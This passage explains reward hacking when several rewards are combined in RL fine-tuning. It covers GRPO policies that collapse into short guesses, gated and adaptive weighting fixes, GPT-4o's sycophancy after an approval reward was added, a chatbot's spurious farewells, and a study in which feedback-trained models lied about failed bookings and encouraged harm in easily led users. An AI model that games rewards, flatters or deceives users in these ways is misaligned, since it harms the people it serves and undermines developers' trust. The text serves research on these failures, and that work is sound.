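Li and colleagues explain the failure with a toy model of a single prompt. The policy can guess, try to solve the problem, or do something that gets no reward. A guess is always short. Guessing and solving each produce a short correct answer with probability $\eta$. When solving doesn't produce a short correct answer, it produces a long correct one with probability $\rho$.

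| Outcome | Guessing | Solving |
|---|---:|---:|
| Correct and short | $\eta$ | $\eta$ |
| Wrong but short | $1-\eta$ | 0 |
| Correct but long | 0 | $(1-\eta)\rho$ |
| Wrong and long | 0 | $(1-\eta)(1-\rho)$ |

Let $f(c,b)$ be the combined reward for a response with correctness reward $c$ and brevity reward $b$. The expected rewards are

$$E_{\text{guess}} = \eta f(1,1) + (1-\eta) f(0,1),$$

$$E_{\text{solve}} = \eta f(1,1) + (1-\eta)\big[\rho f(1,0) + (1-\rho) f(0,0)\big].$$

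A symmetric rule such as the average treats the two rewards alike, so $f(0,1) = f(1,0)$. Subtracting the second line from the first then gives the expected advantage of guessing:

$$E_{\text{guess}} - E_{\text{solve}} = (1-\eta)(1-\rho)\big(f(1,0) - f(0,0)\big).$$

Guessing earns more than trying to solve the problem whenever $\eta$ and $\rho$ are below 1, because guessing always earns at least one of the two rewards, while an attempt to solve the problem sometimes earns neither. If $f$ is the average of the two rewards, $f(1,0)$ is 0.5 and $f(0,0)$ is 0. With $\eta = 0.1$ and $\rho = 0.9$, guessing then earns 0.55 and solving earns 0.505, a difference of $0.9 \times 0.1 \times 0.5 = 0.045$.

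Suppose the designer's true reward gives correctness a weight of 0.9 and brevity a weight of 0.1. Guessing is correct 10% of the time and always short, so its true reward is $0.9 \times 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.19$. Solving is correct 91% of the time and short 10% of the time, so its true reward is $0.9 \times 0.91 + 0.1 \times 0.1 \approx 0.83$. Guessing therefore scores slightly higher than solving on the averaged reward but much lower on the true one.

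Li and colleagues proved that GRPO's average update eventually takes the probability of guessing to 1 from any starting policy, even one that mostly solves problems. The predicted shift is unrealistically slow, though. In this example the policy needs about 10,000 updates to reach 99% guessing, and with $\rho = 0.5$ and $\eta = 0.8$ one starting policy needs a million. The real models, which were trained for 500 steps, probably collapsed faster because their problems were much harder than $\rho = 0.9$ suggests.

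### Whether this is reward hacking

The verdict depends on what the designer wants. If $w_c$ is the true weight on correctness and $w_b$ the true weight on brevity, solving has a higher true reward than guessing by

$$(1-\eta)(\rho w_c - w_b).$$

Li and colleagues therefore count the outcome as hacking only if $\rho w_c > w_b$. The condition holds in the example, since 0.81 is greater than 0.1. On a harder problem with $\rho = 0.1$, the same weights give 0.09, which is less than 0.1, so the condition fails. A designer whose priorities matched these weights would prefer the guess there, because a long attempt would rarely succeed.

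The same test works on the trained Qwen3-4B policies. The next table shows each policy's average reward under three possible statements of what the designer wants, calculated from the measured rates in the earlier table.

| Policy trained on | Equal weights | Correctness 0.9, brevity 0.1 | Gated reward |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Correctness only | 0.351 | 0.473 | 0.311 |
| Average of the two | 0.604 | 0.286 | 0.207 |
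| Gated reward | 0.572 | 0.465 | 0.385 |

A designer who really values correctness and brevity equally should prefer the model that guesses, so training gave them what they wanted. The gated policy becomes the best of the three once the weight on correctness exceeds about 0.56, and the policy trained on correctness alone is best above about 0.89.

Few people who ask for short answers would accept those equal weights, since they want short answers that are also correct. A weighted sum can't represent that preference, because it adds the same bonus for brevity to a wrong answer as to a correct one. On this reading, each reward is accurate, but their combination doesn't match what people want. One could also blame the brevity reward itself, which measures length correctly but applies to wrong answers, where length hardly matters. It would then be much like the proxies of Pan and colleagues that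 measured the right quantity over the wrong area.

On a Pareto chart of accuracy against the share of short responses, the three trained policies lie at (0.503, 0.199), (0.438, 0.705) and (0.207, 1.000). None dominates another, so the guessing model, at (0.207, 1.000), counts as Pareto optimal. Re-scoring the policies with other measures of correctness and length wouldn't remove it from the front, because both axes are already accurate. But if the second axis shows the share of responses that are both correct and short, the guessing model moves to (0.207, 0.207), and the gated policy at (0.438, 0.332) dominates it.

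### Why a smaller bonus may not help

Qwen3-4B still ended up guessing when Li and colleagues gave brevity less weight. They trained it on the same task with weights of 0.9 for correctness and 0.1 for brevity, and its pass@4 was 0.213. The resulting policy scored only 0.280 on this weighted reward, while the policy trained on correctness alone scored 0.473 on it. Because the run fell far short of maximising its own training reward, its failure can't be explained as a model maximising the wrong reward.

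The cause is GRPO's division by the standard deviation, which cancels the size of the bonus when the rest of the reward is the same for every response in the group. Suppose the policy writes eight responses to a hard problem, all of them wrong and only one short. The short response gets an advantage of 2.65 whether the bonus is 0.1 or 0.001.

The weights matter again if one of the other responses is correct but long. That response receives a reward of 0.9, and the short guess has an advantage of about −0.08. A short guess therefore gains a lot in groups without a correct answer and loses almost nothing in a group with one. At the starting model's accuracy of 0.049, a group of eight would contain no correct answer at least two thirds of the time.

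In the two-strategy model, lowering the brevity weight works when problems are easy enough. Li and colleagues computed the largest brevity weight, as a fraction of the correctness weight, at which solving still earns more reward than the other strategy. These figures assume that no response is both correct and short.

| $\rho$ | Without division by the standard deviation | GRPO, policy starts at 85% solving | GRPO, policy starts at 60% guessing |
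|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.52 | 0.29 |
| 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.21 | 0 |

When $\rho$ is at least 0.75, any brevity weight below the correctness weight is safe under GRPO. The zero in the last row means that guessing won at every ratio tested, down to one thousandth. Real training data mixes easy and hard problems, so a weight that is safe for one problem can fail on another.

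Reweighting also worked in one of the main experiments, which added a bonus for negative answers. With a weight of 0.9 on correctness and 0.1 on the bonus, Qwen3-4B reached a pass@4 of 0.616, close to the 0.634 it reached with correctness alone. With the same weights, the smaller Qwen3-1.7B gave negative answers 99.9% of the time and had a pass@4 of 0.040. That model collapsed at all five bonus weights tested, from 0.1 to 0.5, although it took longer at lower weights.

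According to the model, removing the division by the standard deviation should make a small bonus safer on problems of moderate difficulty. Li and colleagues tested this variant only with equal weights, where it failed as the model predicts, with a pass@4 of 0.212 on Qwen3-4B. Most of their runs had no KL penalty. A weak penalty of 0.01 didn't prevent the collapse, while a penalty of 1 kept the models from learning much. They tested no values in between.

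Removing the bonus later may not repair the damage. The researchers adapted the constrained method of Moskovitz and colleagues so that the weight on brevity would fall to zero once more than half of the responses were short. The weight reached zero within about 20 steps of that point, and training continued on correctness alone, but Qwen3-4B finished with a pass@4 of 0.222. Once nearly every response is a bare guess, the correctness reward has hardly any worked solutions to reinforce. The test of constrained training was limited because the adapted version could stop rewarding brevity but couldn't penalise it.

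### Normalising each reward separately

Adding rewards before GRPO normalises them also hides useful differences. *GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with two responses and two rewards, each 0 or 1. If one response earns neither reward, GRPO gives it an advantage of −0.71 and the other response 0.71, whether the other earns one reward or both.

Their method, GDPO (Group reward-Decoupled Normalization Policy Optimization), first normalises each reward within the group and then adds the results:

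$$A_i = \sum_k w_k\,\frac{r_{k,i} - \operatorname{mean}(r_{k,1},\dots,r_{k,G})}{\operatorname{std}(r_{k,1},\dots,r_{k,G})}.$$

Here $r_{k,i}$ is reward $k$ for response $i$, $w_k$ is its weight and $G$ is the number of responses in the group. GDPO then normalises these advantages again across the whole training batch. In the example, the response that earns both rewards now gets 1.41. The weights also keep some effect because they multiply rewards that GDPO has already normalised.

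MO-GRPO, an earlier method, adds the normalised rewards with equal weights and leaves out the final step, so it doesn't prioritise correctness. In a group of eight with one long correct answer and one short wrong one, both receive an advantage of 2.27. If the group has no correct answer, only brevity distinguishes the responses. Li and colleagues found that, with the brevity bonus, MO-GRPO reduced Qwen3-4B's pass@4 to 0.217, about as low as ordinary averaging did.

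Liu and colleagues had better results with GDPO on math problems with a limit on response length. Compared with GRPO, it raised accuracy on the AIME competition problems by up to 6.3% for DeepSeek-R1-1.5B and 2.3% for Qwen3-4B-Instruct, and kept more responses within the limit. But they too found that weights often fail when one objective is much easier than another, and that the model may keep pursuing the easy reward even when its weight is low.

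### Giving brevity credit only to correct answers

The gated reward removes the credit for short wrong answers altogether. With one bonus, it is

$$f_{\text{gate}}(c,b) = c\,\frac{1+\lambda b}{1+\lambda},$$

where $c$ and $b$ are the correctness and brevity rewards and $\lambda$ sets the size of the bonus. At $\lambda = 1$, which Li and colleagues used in their main experiments, a wrong answer earns 0 at any length, a long correct answer earns 0.5 and a short correct answer earns 1.

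In the worked example, guessing now earns 0.1 and solving earns 0.505. A group with no correct answer produces no update, because all its rewards are zero. Li and colleagues proved that training leads to solving rather than guessing from any starting policy, as long as $\rho$ is above zero and $\eta$ is below one.

Liu and colleagues had already described a rule that grants an easy reward only when a harder one passes a threshold, and they credited earlier work with the idea. When both rewards are either 0 or 1, that rule gives the same values as the gate, apart from a constant factor that GRPO cancels. Li and colleagues added the proof, the comparison with other rules, and a way to choose which reward should control the gate.

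A simpler rule, which rewards only answers that are both correct and short, failed on the brevity task, where it gave Qwen3-4B a pass@4 of 0.219. When both rewards are 0 or 1, this rule is the same as multiplying them, as OpenAI did with its graded scores for helpfulness and safety. A bare guess is right about a fifth of the time and always short, so its average reward is about 0.2. The policy trained on correctness alone would average only 0.118, because most of its correct answers are too long. The gate avoids this by giving long correct answers half the reward.

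Compared with training on correctness alone, the gate made Qwen3-4B's responses 44% shorter but still lowered pass@4 by about five points. The share of responses that were short and wrong rose from 8% to 37%. Those responses earned nothing, so the share probably rose because the model tried shorter solutions and made more mistakes. Changing $\lambda$ from 0.25 to 4 had little effect on Qwen3-1.7B. Its single-attempt accuracy stayed between 0.254 and 0.282, below the 0.310 it reached when trained on correctness alone.

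### Choosing which reward to trust

A gate requires developers to choose one primary reward. For mathematics the choice is obvious, but Li and colleagues also propose a way to choose without knowing what the rewards mean. They train a separate copy of the starting model on each reward for 300 steps and measure how far each copy has moved. The reward that moved the model least becomes the anchor, which controls the gate. They then discard the copies and restart training from the original model. They call the method Trust-Anchored Gating.

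The distance is the KL divergence of the trained copy from the starting model, averaged per token on text that the trained copy writes:

$$\text{drift}_k = \frac{\mathbb{E}\big[\log \pi_k(y \mid x) - \log \pi_0(y \mid x)\big]}{\mathbb{E}\big[\,|y|\,\big]}, \qquad y \sim \pi_k(\cdot \mid x).$$

In this formula, $\pi_0$ is the starting model, $\pi_k$ is the copy trained on reward $k$, and $|y|$ is the number of tokens in a response. If training on a reward leads the model to respond in a strange way, such as replying with only a number, the starting model will give that text a very low probability and the drift will be large.

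For Qwen3-4B, the drift was 4.18 with the brevity reward and 1.01 with correctness. In the programming task, it was 0.69 with the speed bonus and 0.040 with correctness. Correctness moved the model least in all eight comparisons with the two Qwen models. Measuring drift on text from the starting model instead would have reversed the order for Qwen3-4B, giving 0.15 for brevity and 0.68 for correctness, because the starting model almost never writes the bare guesses.

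A reward with low drift encourages behaviour the starting model already tends to produce, which isn't always what the model's designers want. Suppose a model initially gives flattering answers 40% of the time and careful ones 10% of the time. In the two-strategy model, training fully on flattery produces a drift of $-\log 0.4 \approx 0.92$, while training fully on care produces $-\log 0.1 \approx 2.30$, so the procedure would make flattery the anchor. Li and colleagues acknowledge that low drift doesn't guarantee agreement with the true reward, and that their method doesn't handle several primary objectives. Their theory also covers only rewards of 0 or 1, and the bonuses in their experiments were artificial.

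### Changing the weights during training

Yuan, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering and Mitigating Aggregation-Induced Reward Hacking in Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning*, found a similar failure with a much looser length limit. They trained models on mathematics with equally weighted rewards for accuracy, format and length. The format reward required a block of reasoning followed by a block with the answer. The length reward stayed at its maximum up to 2,800 tokens and fell to zero at 3,000, so a fairly long solution could still earn all three rewards.

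Between steps 35 and 40 of one run, the average total reward rose from 1.445 to 1.973 out of 3, while accuracy fell from 0.258 to 0.090. The rewards for format and length together rose from 1.187 to 1.883, close to their maximum of 2. By then, most responses were short, well-formatted and wrong. Yuan and colleagues call this reward-profile collapse, because the total doesn't show which rewards a response earned. A correct answer in the wrong format can receive the same total as a wrong answer in the right format.

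Their remedy, Adaptive Multi-Reward Projection (AMRP), updates the weights during training. For each of $K$ rewards, it tracks a running average $\mu_i$, a standard deviation $\sigma_i$ and the latest change in the average, $\Delta_i$. The new weight is

$$w_i = K\,\frac{S_iV_iP_i}{\sum_j S_jV_jP_j},$$

with

$$S_i = \operatorname{sp}\big(k_s(\bar\mu-\mu_i)\big), \qquad V_i = 1 + k_v\frac{\sigma_i}{\mu_i+\epsilon}, \qquad P_i = \operatorname{sp}(-k_p\Delta_i).$$

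The function $\operatorname{sp}(z) = \ln(1+e^z)$ is always positive and grows with $z$. The term $\bar\mu$ is the mean of the running averages, and $\epsilon$ is a very small number that prevents division by zero. A reward gains weight if its average is lower than the others', if it varies a lot, or if it has stopped improving. The constants $k_s$, $k_v$ and $k_p$ set the strength of each effect.

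For example, suppose accuracy averages 0.10 with a standard deviation of 0.30, format and length both average 0.95 with a standard deviation of 0.22, and none of the three is changing. With the constants that Yuan and colleagues used for mathematics, accuracy gets a weight of about 2.87 and the other two get about 0.07 each. A well-formatted wrong answer of acceptable length then gets a reward of 0.13, instead of the 2 it would get under equal weights.

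The method improved accuracy on mathematics, at some cost to the other scores. The figures below are averages over three benchmarks for Qwen3-4B-Instruct.

| Training | Accuracy | Format | Length |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 55.9 | 25.6 | 56.4 |
| GRPO, equal weights | 37.5 | 94.4 | 94.2 |
| GRPO, fixed weights of 1.5, 0.75 and 0.75 | 45.9 | 97.2 | 97.1 |
| GRPO, AMRP | 60.7 | 70.2 | 69.3 |
| GDPO, equal weights | 52.5 | 86.2 | 85.8 |
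| GDPO, AMRP | 57.2 | 66.4 | 65.8 |
| PPO, equal weights | 54.3 | 53.5 | 55.8 |
| PPO, AMRP | 57.8 | 49.3 | 59.4 |

If all three qualities mattered equally, GRPO with equal weights would be better than GRPO with AMRP, with an average score of 75.4 rather than 66.7. Preferring AMRP therefore depends on judging that accuracy matters more. A fixed preference for accuracy also helped, but much less. Using that preference only to set AMRP's starting weights gave an accuracy of 57.4. Building it into AMRP throughout training gave 60.2, about the same as AMRP without it.

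With the same equal weights, GDPO and PPO kept accuracy far higher than GRPO did, which suggests that the training algorithm is a large part of the problem. These results seem to conflict with MO-GRPO's failure in Li and colleagues' experiments. One possible explanation is that a correct answer fits easily within 2,800 tokens but often not within 200. In the two-strategy model with $\rho = 0.9$ and groups of eight, MO-GRPO can keep solving problems once $\eta$, the chance of satisfying both rewards, exceeds 0.18.

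On questions that required cited sources, AMRP improved both objectives. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct scored 65.7 for correctness and 85.4 for citations with AMRP, compared with 37.4 and 81.0 with equal weights. The equal-weight policy wasn't on the Pareto front, so its low correctness score isn't evidence that correct answers conflict with good citations. In one response, a model cited a passage that named Rob Davies, the correct answer, but its own text described the Department of Trade and Industry and never named him.

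Gains were small on open-ended prompts, where the rewards for helpfulness, correctness and coherence mostly rise together. The average score rose from 78.9 to 79.5 for Qwen and from 81.0 to 81.5 for Llama, as measured by the reward model used in training. The main results come from single runs. On mathematics, the reported settings for AMRP gave the highest average accuracy of those tested. The weakest settings gave 54.5, slightly below the untrained model, but all the settings did much better than equal weights under GRPO.

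### A search agent with five rewards

Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, describes a collapse in an agent that answers questions by searching a collection of documents. The agent was a model with 4 billion parameters. Its main reward was F1, a score from 0 to 1 for the overlap between its answer and the correct one. It also earned points when its answer matched the retrieved text, and lost points for using the search tool too often, repeating queries and writing malformed tool calls:

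$$r = F_1 + w_g g - w_c c - w_d d - w_m m.$$

The four added terms measure grounding in the retrieved text ($g$), search cost ($c$), duplicate queries ($d$) and malformed calls ($m$), each with its own weight. An agent could do well on all four without answering correctly.

At step 500, about 26.8% of the agent's answers to held-out questions matched the correct answer exactly. By step 1,000 this had fallen to about 19.9%, although the training score had risen to around 0.50 and the grounding score was about 88%. The agent was making roughly one search per question. At step 1,302 training broke down as responses grew too long. Verma doubled the length limit, but training broke down again at step 1,416, so he concluded that the reward was at fault.

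His solution was also a gate, but a gradual one. If $a$ is the sum of the four added terms, the new reward is

$$r = F_1 + F_1\,\sigma(F_1)\,a,$$

where $\sigma$ is the same S-shaped function that turns reward differences into probabilities in a reward model. The multiplier on $a$ is 0 for a completely wrong answer, 0.31 when F1 is 0.5 and 0.73 for a perfect answer. Partly correct answers therefore receive some guidance about how to search. Verma warns that the gate can't help if nearly every answer scores zero, and suggests first training on examples or giving more partial credit.

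The gate also removes penalties from wrong answers. An agent that answers incorrectly gets the same reward whether it searches once or twenty times, so the reward no longer discourages wasted searches on questions the agent can't answer.

Verma's later tests are harder to interpret than the original collapse. A run without the gate didn't collapse but performed worse. A run rewarded on F1 alone collapsed at around step 600 after the agent began searching excessively, whereas rewarding only correctness was safe in Li and colleagues' experiments. Tests that removed one added term at a time were unfinished. The accuracy figures are also uncertain, since two evaluations of a later version of the agent, each with 500 questions per dataset, gave averages of 30.8% and 23.1%. That unexplained gap is larger than the fall from 26.8% to 19.9% in the original run.

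## User approval as an added reward in GPT-4o

The collapses in the previous section happened before the public used the models. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, that may have failed for a similar reason. The updated model flattered users and agreed with them when it shouldn't have, a behavior called sycophancy. Among other changes, OpenAI had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of responses.

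### The update and its withdrawal

According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company began rolling out the GPT-4o update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday it had decided the model was not behaving as expected. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation. On Monday 28 April it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. Besides flattering users, the updated model had validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

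OpenAI said in its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. In a more specific account on 2 May, it said the update had combined several changes, including to its use of feedback, memory and newer data, each of which had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI's early assessment was that together these changes weakened its primary reward, which "had been holding sycophancy in check", and that user feedback probably amplified the shift. Memory made sycophancy worse in some cases, but OpenAI had no evidence of a broad effect.

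This explanation is plausible, but outsiders can't check it. OpenAI published no reward weights, training curves or sycophancy scores from before and after the update, and no results from a model trained without the new reward. The first account describes thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback as a regular part of training, while the second describes an additional reward, so it is not entirely clear what was new. Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI employee quoted in *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*, considered any use of thumbs-up data risky.

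### How an added reward weakens the primary one

In a weighted sum, a new reward reduces the relative influence of the existing ones even if their weights stay the same. Suppose a user states a false belief, and the model can either agree or correct it. The primary reward scores the correction 0.2 points higher, while the approval reward scores agreement 1 point higher. With weight $w$ on approval and $1-w$ on the primary reward, agreement leads by

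$$w - 0.2(1-w) = 1.2w - 0.2.$$

If the starting model agrees 20% of the time and $\beta = 0.1$, the exact solution gives the following rates.

| Weight on approval | Lead of agreement | Share of responses that agree |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | −0.20 | 3% |
| 0.1 | −0.08 | 10% |
| 0.2 | 0.04 | 27% |
| 0.3 | 0.16 | 55% |

With no weight on user approval, the primary reward makes the model much less sycophantic. A weight of 0.1 undoes part of that improvement, and a weight of 0.2 leaves the model more sycophantic than before training.

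The example also shows that changes can be harmful together even if each looks harmless alone. If each of two changes shifts the lead by 0.12 towards agreement, either one alone raises the rate from 3% to 10%, still below the starting model's 20%, but both together raise it to 27%.

Average scores would barely show the problem. If 5% of prompts contain a false belief, raising the approval weight from 0 to 0.3 lowers the average primary reward by about 0.005 and raises average approval by 0.026. On a chart of those two rewards, this looks like a good tradeoff, and the rise in sycophancy from 3% to 55% doesn't appear because neither axis measures it.

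Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, derived a general rule for such shifts. Let $g$ be 1 if a response agrees with the user's false belief and 0 otherwise. When the KL penalty is strong, the change in the rate of agreement is approximately the covariance between $g$ and the reward among the starting model's responses, divided by $\beta$. For a weighted sum of a primary reward $r_p$ and an approval reward $r_a$, this becomes

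$$\Delta \approx \frac{1}{\beta}\Big[(1-w)\operatorname{Cov}(g,r_p) + w\operatorname{Cov}(g,r_a)\Big].$$

In the example, the two covariances are −0.032 and 0.16, so they cancel at a weight of one sixth. Below that weight, approval still pulls towards agreement, but the primary reward outweighs it. The rule holds for any behaviour $g$, measured or not. It also implies that if a model almost never agrees with false beliefs at the start, it will shift little when the penalty is strong.

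Shapira and colleagues tested how often real reward models favour agreement. They took factual questions in which the user suggested or insisted on a wrong answer, generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting responses to each, and scored the responses with public reward models. Agreement received the higher average reward on roughly 30–40% of the prompts. When they sampled several responses and kept the highest-scoring one, sampling more responses made sycophancy more common on those prompts and less common on the others. Correction scored higher on most prompts, so an ordinary reward model could well restrain sycophancy overall, as OpenAI says its own did.

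They also derived the smallest penalty on agreement that stops training from raising it above the starting rate. In the example with a weight of 0.3, that penalty is 0.16 points and brings agreement back to 20%, still far above the 3% that the primary reward alone would produce. They didn't train a model with this penalty. The penalty would require a program that detects agreement reliably, and the policy might learn to exploit that program's errors too.

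### A similar reward with published weights

Researchers at Meta published the kind of figures that OpenAI withheld. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model to predict whether a user of the company's chatbot would mark a response with a heart, called a Love reaction. They then trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, all with weights of 0.7 on helpfulness and 0.3 on safety, and varied only the weight on Love. Each version received at least a million prompts in a live test.

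| | No Love reward | Weight 0.1 | Weight 0.3 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Helpfulness as a share of total weight | 70% | 64% | 54% |
| Change in rate of Love reactions | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Change in helpfulness score | – | −4% | −16% |
| Responses containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

Users reacted with a heart to about one message in a thousand, so the 28% gain means roughly 28 more hearts per 100,000 messages. Helpfulness fell even though its reward was positively correlated with the Love reward. Safety scores also fell by similar amounts in both versions.

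The farewells came from a spurious correlation. Users often leave a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation, and messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to receive one. At a weight of 0.3, the model sometimes said goodbye turn after turn while the user was continuing the conversation. Han and colleagues reported no visible reward hacking at a weight of 0.1, but that model already said "bye" nearly three times as often as the baseline and asked about half as many follow-up questions. A chart of helpfulness, safety and Love scores would show neither change.

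They optimised the three rewards as separate tasks on different sets of prompts, so the weights mainly determined how much training went to each task. As a possible remedy, they suggest rewarding approval only when a response also has a high helpfulness score, like the gate that rewards brevity only in correct answers. The study didn't measure sycophancy, so it supports OpenAI's account of competing rewards but not the specific claim about agreement.

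### Approval and benefit

A thumbs-up records a user's immediate impression of a response. The intended objective is for the response to benefit the user, and whether it does may depend on facts the user doesn't know or on later consequences. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested whether approval and benefit can move in opposite directions in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*.

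In one experiment, 804 people imagined themselves in a dispute and read an AI response that either took their side or agreed with the human consensus that they were in the wrong. In another, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot over eight rounds. The researchers had instructed the chatbot either to endorse users' actions about as often as commercial models do, or not to.

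| Effect of the sycophantic version | Imagined dispute | Own conflict |
|---|---:|---:|
| Belief that one was in the right | +62% | +25% |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −28% | −10% |
| Rated quality of the response | +9% | +9% |

Participants also trusted the sycophantic version more and were more willing to use it again. A reward fitted to their ratings would therefore favour responses that made them surer of themselves and less inclined to apologise. It is less certain whether this harmed them in the real conflicts, because the researchers heard only one side and some participants may have been right. The study also measured participants' intentions straight after the conversation, not their later behaviour.

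### What OpenAI's checks showed

Before release, OpenAI's offline evaluations, which cover areas such as mathematics, coding, chat and personality, generally looked good. No evaluation used in release decisions tracked sycophancy, although OpenAI had discussed the risk and was researching related problems. The safety evaluations that could block a release mostly concerned harm by malicious users, so they were unlikely to catch a model that harmed users by agreeing with them.

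OpenAI also ran A/B tests, which give a small share of users the new model and compare the results. These users seemed to like it. But the tests relied on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns, so they had the same error as the reward they were supposed to check. Measuring approval more precisely would not have helped. Across ten earlier versions of Meta's model, the predicted and actual rates of Love reactions correlated at 0.95, but this shows only that the reward model predicted approval well.

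Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. Nobody had asked them to look for sycophancy, and some were more concerned about the change in tone and style. Expert testing was the only one of these checks that gave a warning, and it depended least on user approval. OpenAI released the model anyway because of the positive results from users, and later called that decision wrong.

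Afterwards, OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process and treat problems with behaviour, such as deception or personality, as grounds for blocking a release, even when A/B tests look good. It also promised to give more weight to hands-on testing, improve its other evaluations, and consider an optional trial phase in which users could give direct feedback.

In its first account, OpenAI also promised to give more weight to long-term user satisfaction. This could help if users later regret advice they had liked, but return visits would be a poor measure of long-term satisfaction. Cheng and colleagues' participants were more willing to return to the sycophantic chatbot, and Han and colleagues found that new users who gave more Love reactions were more likely to still be active in their second week.

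### Training on approval alone

An earlier study shows what can happen at the end of the front where approval has all the weight. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on ratings from users simulated by language models. In each round, the simulated users rated the model's conversations, and the researchers used the best- and worst-rated ones as good and bad examples for further training. The conversations started from about 128,000 invented situations of four kinds: therapy-like talks, bookings, advice on risky actions, and political questions.

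The starting model had already had safety training, but it began behaving harmfully within a few rounds. In the therapy-like conversations, it encouraged users who wanted to take drugs or commit violence. When its booking tool failed, it told users that the booking had succeeded, because they couldn't see the error and rated the lie more highly. Gemma-2 models with up to 27 billion parameters also became more harmful after this training.

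Williams and colleagues then limited the bad incentive to 2% of the users in the therapy-like conversations. Only these users, whose profiles suggested they were easily led, rated harmful encouragement highly. The model learned to recognise them and encourage their harmful plans while giving everyone else suitable advice. A behaviour confined to 2% of users can change an overall rate by at most two percentage points, so an average over all users would hardly show it. The model scored no differently from the starting model on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity.

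Two attempted remedies had mixed results. Adding safety examples to the training data improved scores on the standard tests but did little to reduce the harm in the therapy-like conversations, even when the examples made up 75% of the data. A chart of approval against test scores could therefore show gains on both axes while the harm continued. Using a second language model to remove harmful conversations from the training data often helped, but in the booking task the trained model stopped lying about failed bookings and instead tried to talk users out of their trips.

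The study did not involve real users, and the researchers chose situations where they expected trouble. It shows that training can produce such strategies when some users reward them, but not how many real users would reward them.

### Sycophancy in released models

Cheng and colleagues also scored 11 released models from companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. On general requests for advice, the models endorsed users' actions 47% more than human respondents. The researchers also tested the models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. The community had judged the poster to be at fault in every case, but on average the models told the poster they were not at fault in 51% of cases. The models tested were available in 2025, and later ones may score differently.

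Some sycophancy has sources other than approval rewards. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, used multiple-choice questions to compare 13 versions of open models at different stages of training. Even models with no post-training shifted towards a wrong answer when the prompt contained a claim such as "I think the answer is B", and they gave more weight to a claim from a professor than to one from an unreliable stranger.

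By contrast, when the user replied "Are you sure? I don't think that's right", the pretrained models mostly kept their correct answers, while every post-trained version gave them up more often. The increase began with training on example answers, before any preference training. Preference training then reduced the problem in the Tülu 3 models, but in the OLMo 2 models the problem grew at every stage.

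Yao and colleagues also found a flaw in the common practice of measuring sycophancy by how often a model changes its answer. A model switches only if the user's claim moves it by more than its original lead for the correct answer. If a claim moves two models by 2 points each, one with a lead of 1 changes its answer and one with a lead of 5 doesn't. Post-training made these leads about 2 to 20 times larger, so a post-trained model can look more resistant to a claim in the prompt without giving it any less weight.

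These experiments mainly used models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and didn't test flattery or emotional validation, which were a large part of the GPT-4o problem. But they suggest that removing a thumbs-up reward alone would not eliminate sycophancy, because some of it is present before a model is trained on any reward.

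## Image generators trained on several quality scores

Adding a reward to GPT-4o's training probably weakened the restraint that an existing reward had provided. Researchers who train image generators often add rewards to strengthen restraint, because they expect a picture that exploits a flaw in one score to do badly on the others. Experiments with image generators and language models suggest that this works when the scores make different mistakes and fails when they share the same ones.

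### What the scores measure

Most image rewards measure agreement with the prompt, aesthetic appeal or predicted human preference. CLIP, a network that matches pictures with text, rates how well an image fits its prompt. GenEval is stricter and checks details such as the number and colour of objects. Aesthetic Score is a small network that predicts visual appeal from CLIP's internal features. HPS (Human Preference Score) and PickScore predict which images people would choose.

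A developer who combines HPS, PickScore, CLIP and Aesthetic Score is using rewards that are not fully independent, because all four are built on the CLIP network. *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* (Hong, Kao and colleagues, 2026) explains that HPS and PickScore are versions of CLIP fine-tuned on human choices.

### Missing backgrounds

In *Explicit Critic Guidance for Aligning Diffusion Models*, Liang, Zhang and Yang (2026) trained two image generators, Stable Diffusion 1.5 and Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium. These models start from random noise and remove it in 40 or 50 steps, but a reward is available only for the finished picture. The researchers therefore had PPO's additional network predict the final reward from the unfinished image, which let them evaluate each step. When training on several rewards, they gave this network a separate output for each,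 because the rewards differ in scale and depend on different features. With a single shared output, Stable Diffusion 1.5 scored 0.424 on GenEval, compared with 0.499 with separate outputs, and its other two scores were also lower.

When the researchers trained on GenEval alone, the model often drew the requested objects correctly but simplified the composition and left out the background. GenEval does not reward backgrounds, so omitting them did not lower the score. Training on human-preference scores led to recurring styles and colours. A KL penalty slowed both problems, but once a penalised run reached the same reward as an unpenalised one, its images had similar faults.

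Adding HPS to GenEval preserved the objects and produced richer scenes. According to Liang and colleagues, using several rewards delays reward hacking and makes it milder, but shortcuts can still dominate if training runs long enough, so they advise stopping early. They support this with sample images rather than human ratings or a count of missing backgrounds.

Their main multi-reward test weighted CLIP, HPS and GenEval equally. The table shows the results for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium. Each score in the second row comes from a different policy, trained on that reward alone.

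| Training | CLIP | HPS | GenEval |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 0.228 | 0.175 | 0.201 |
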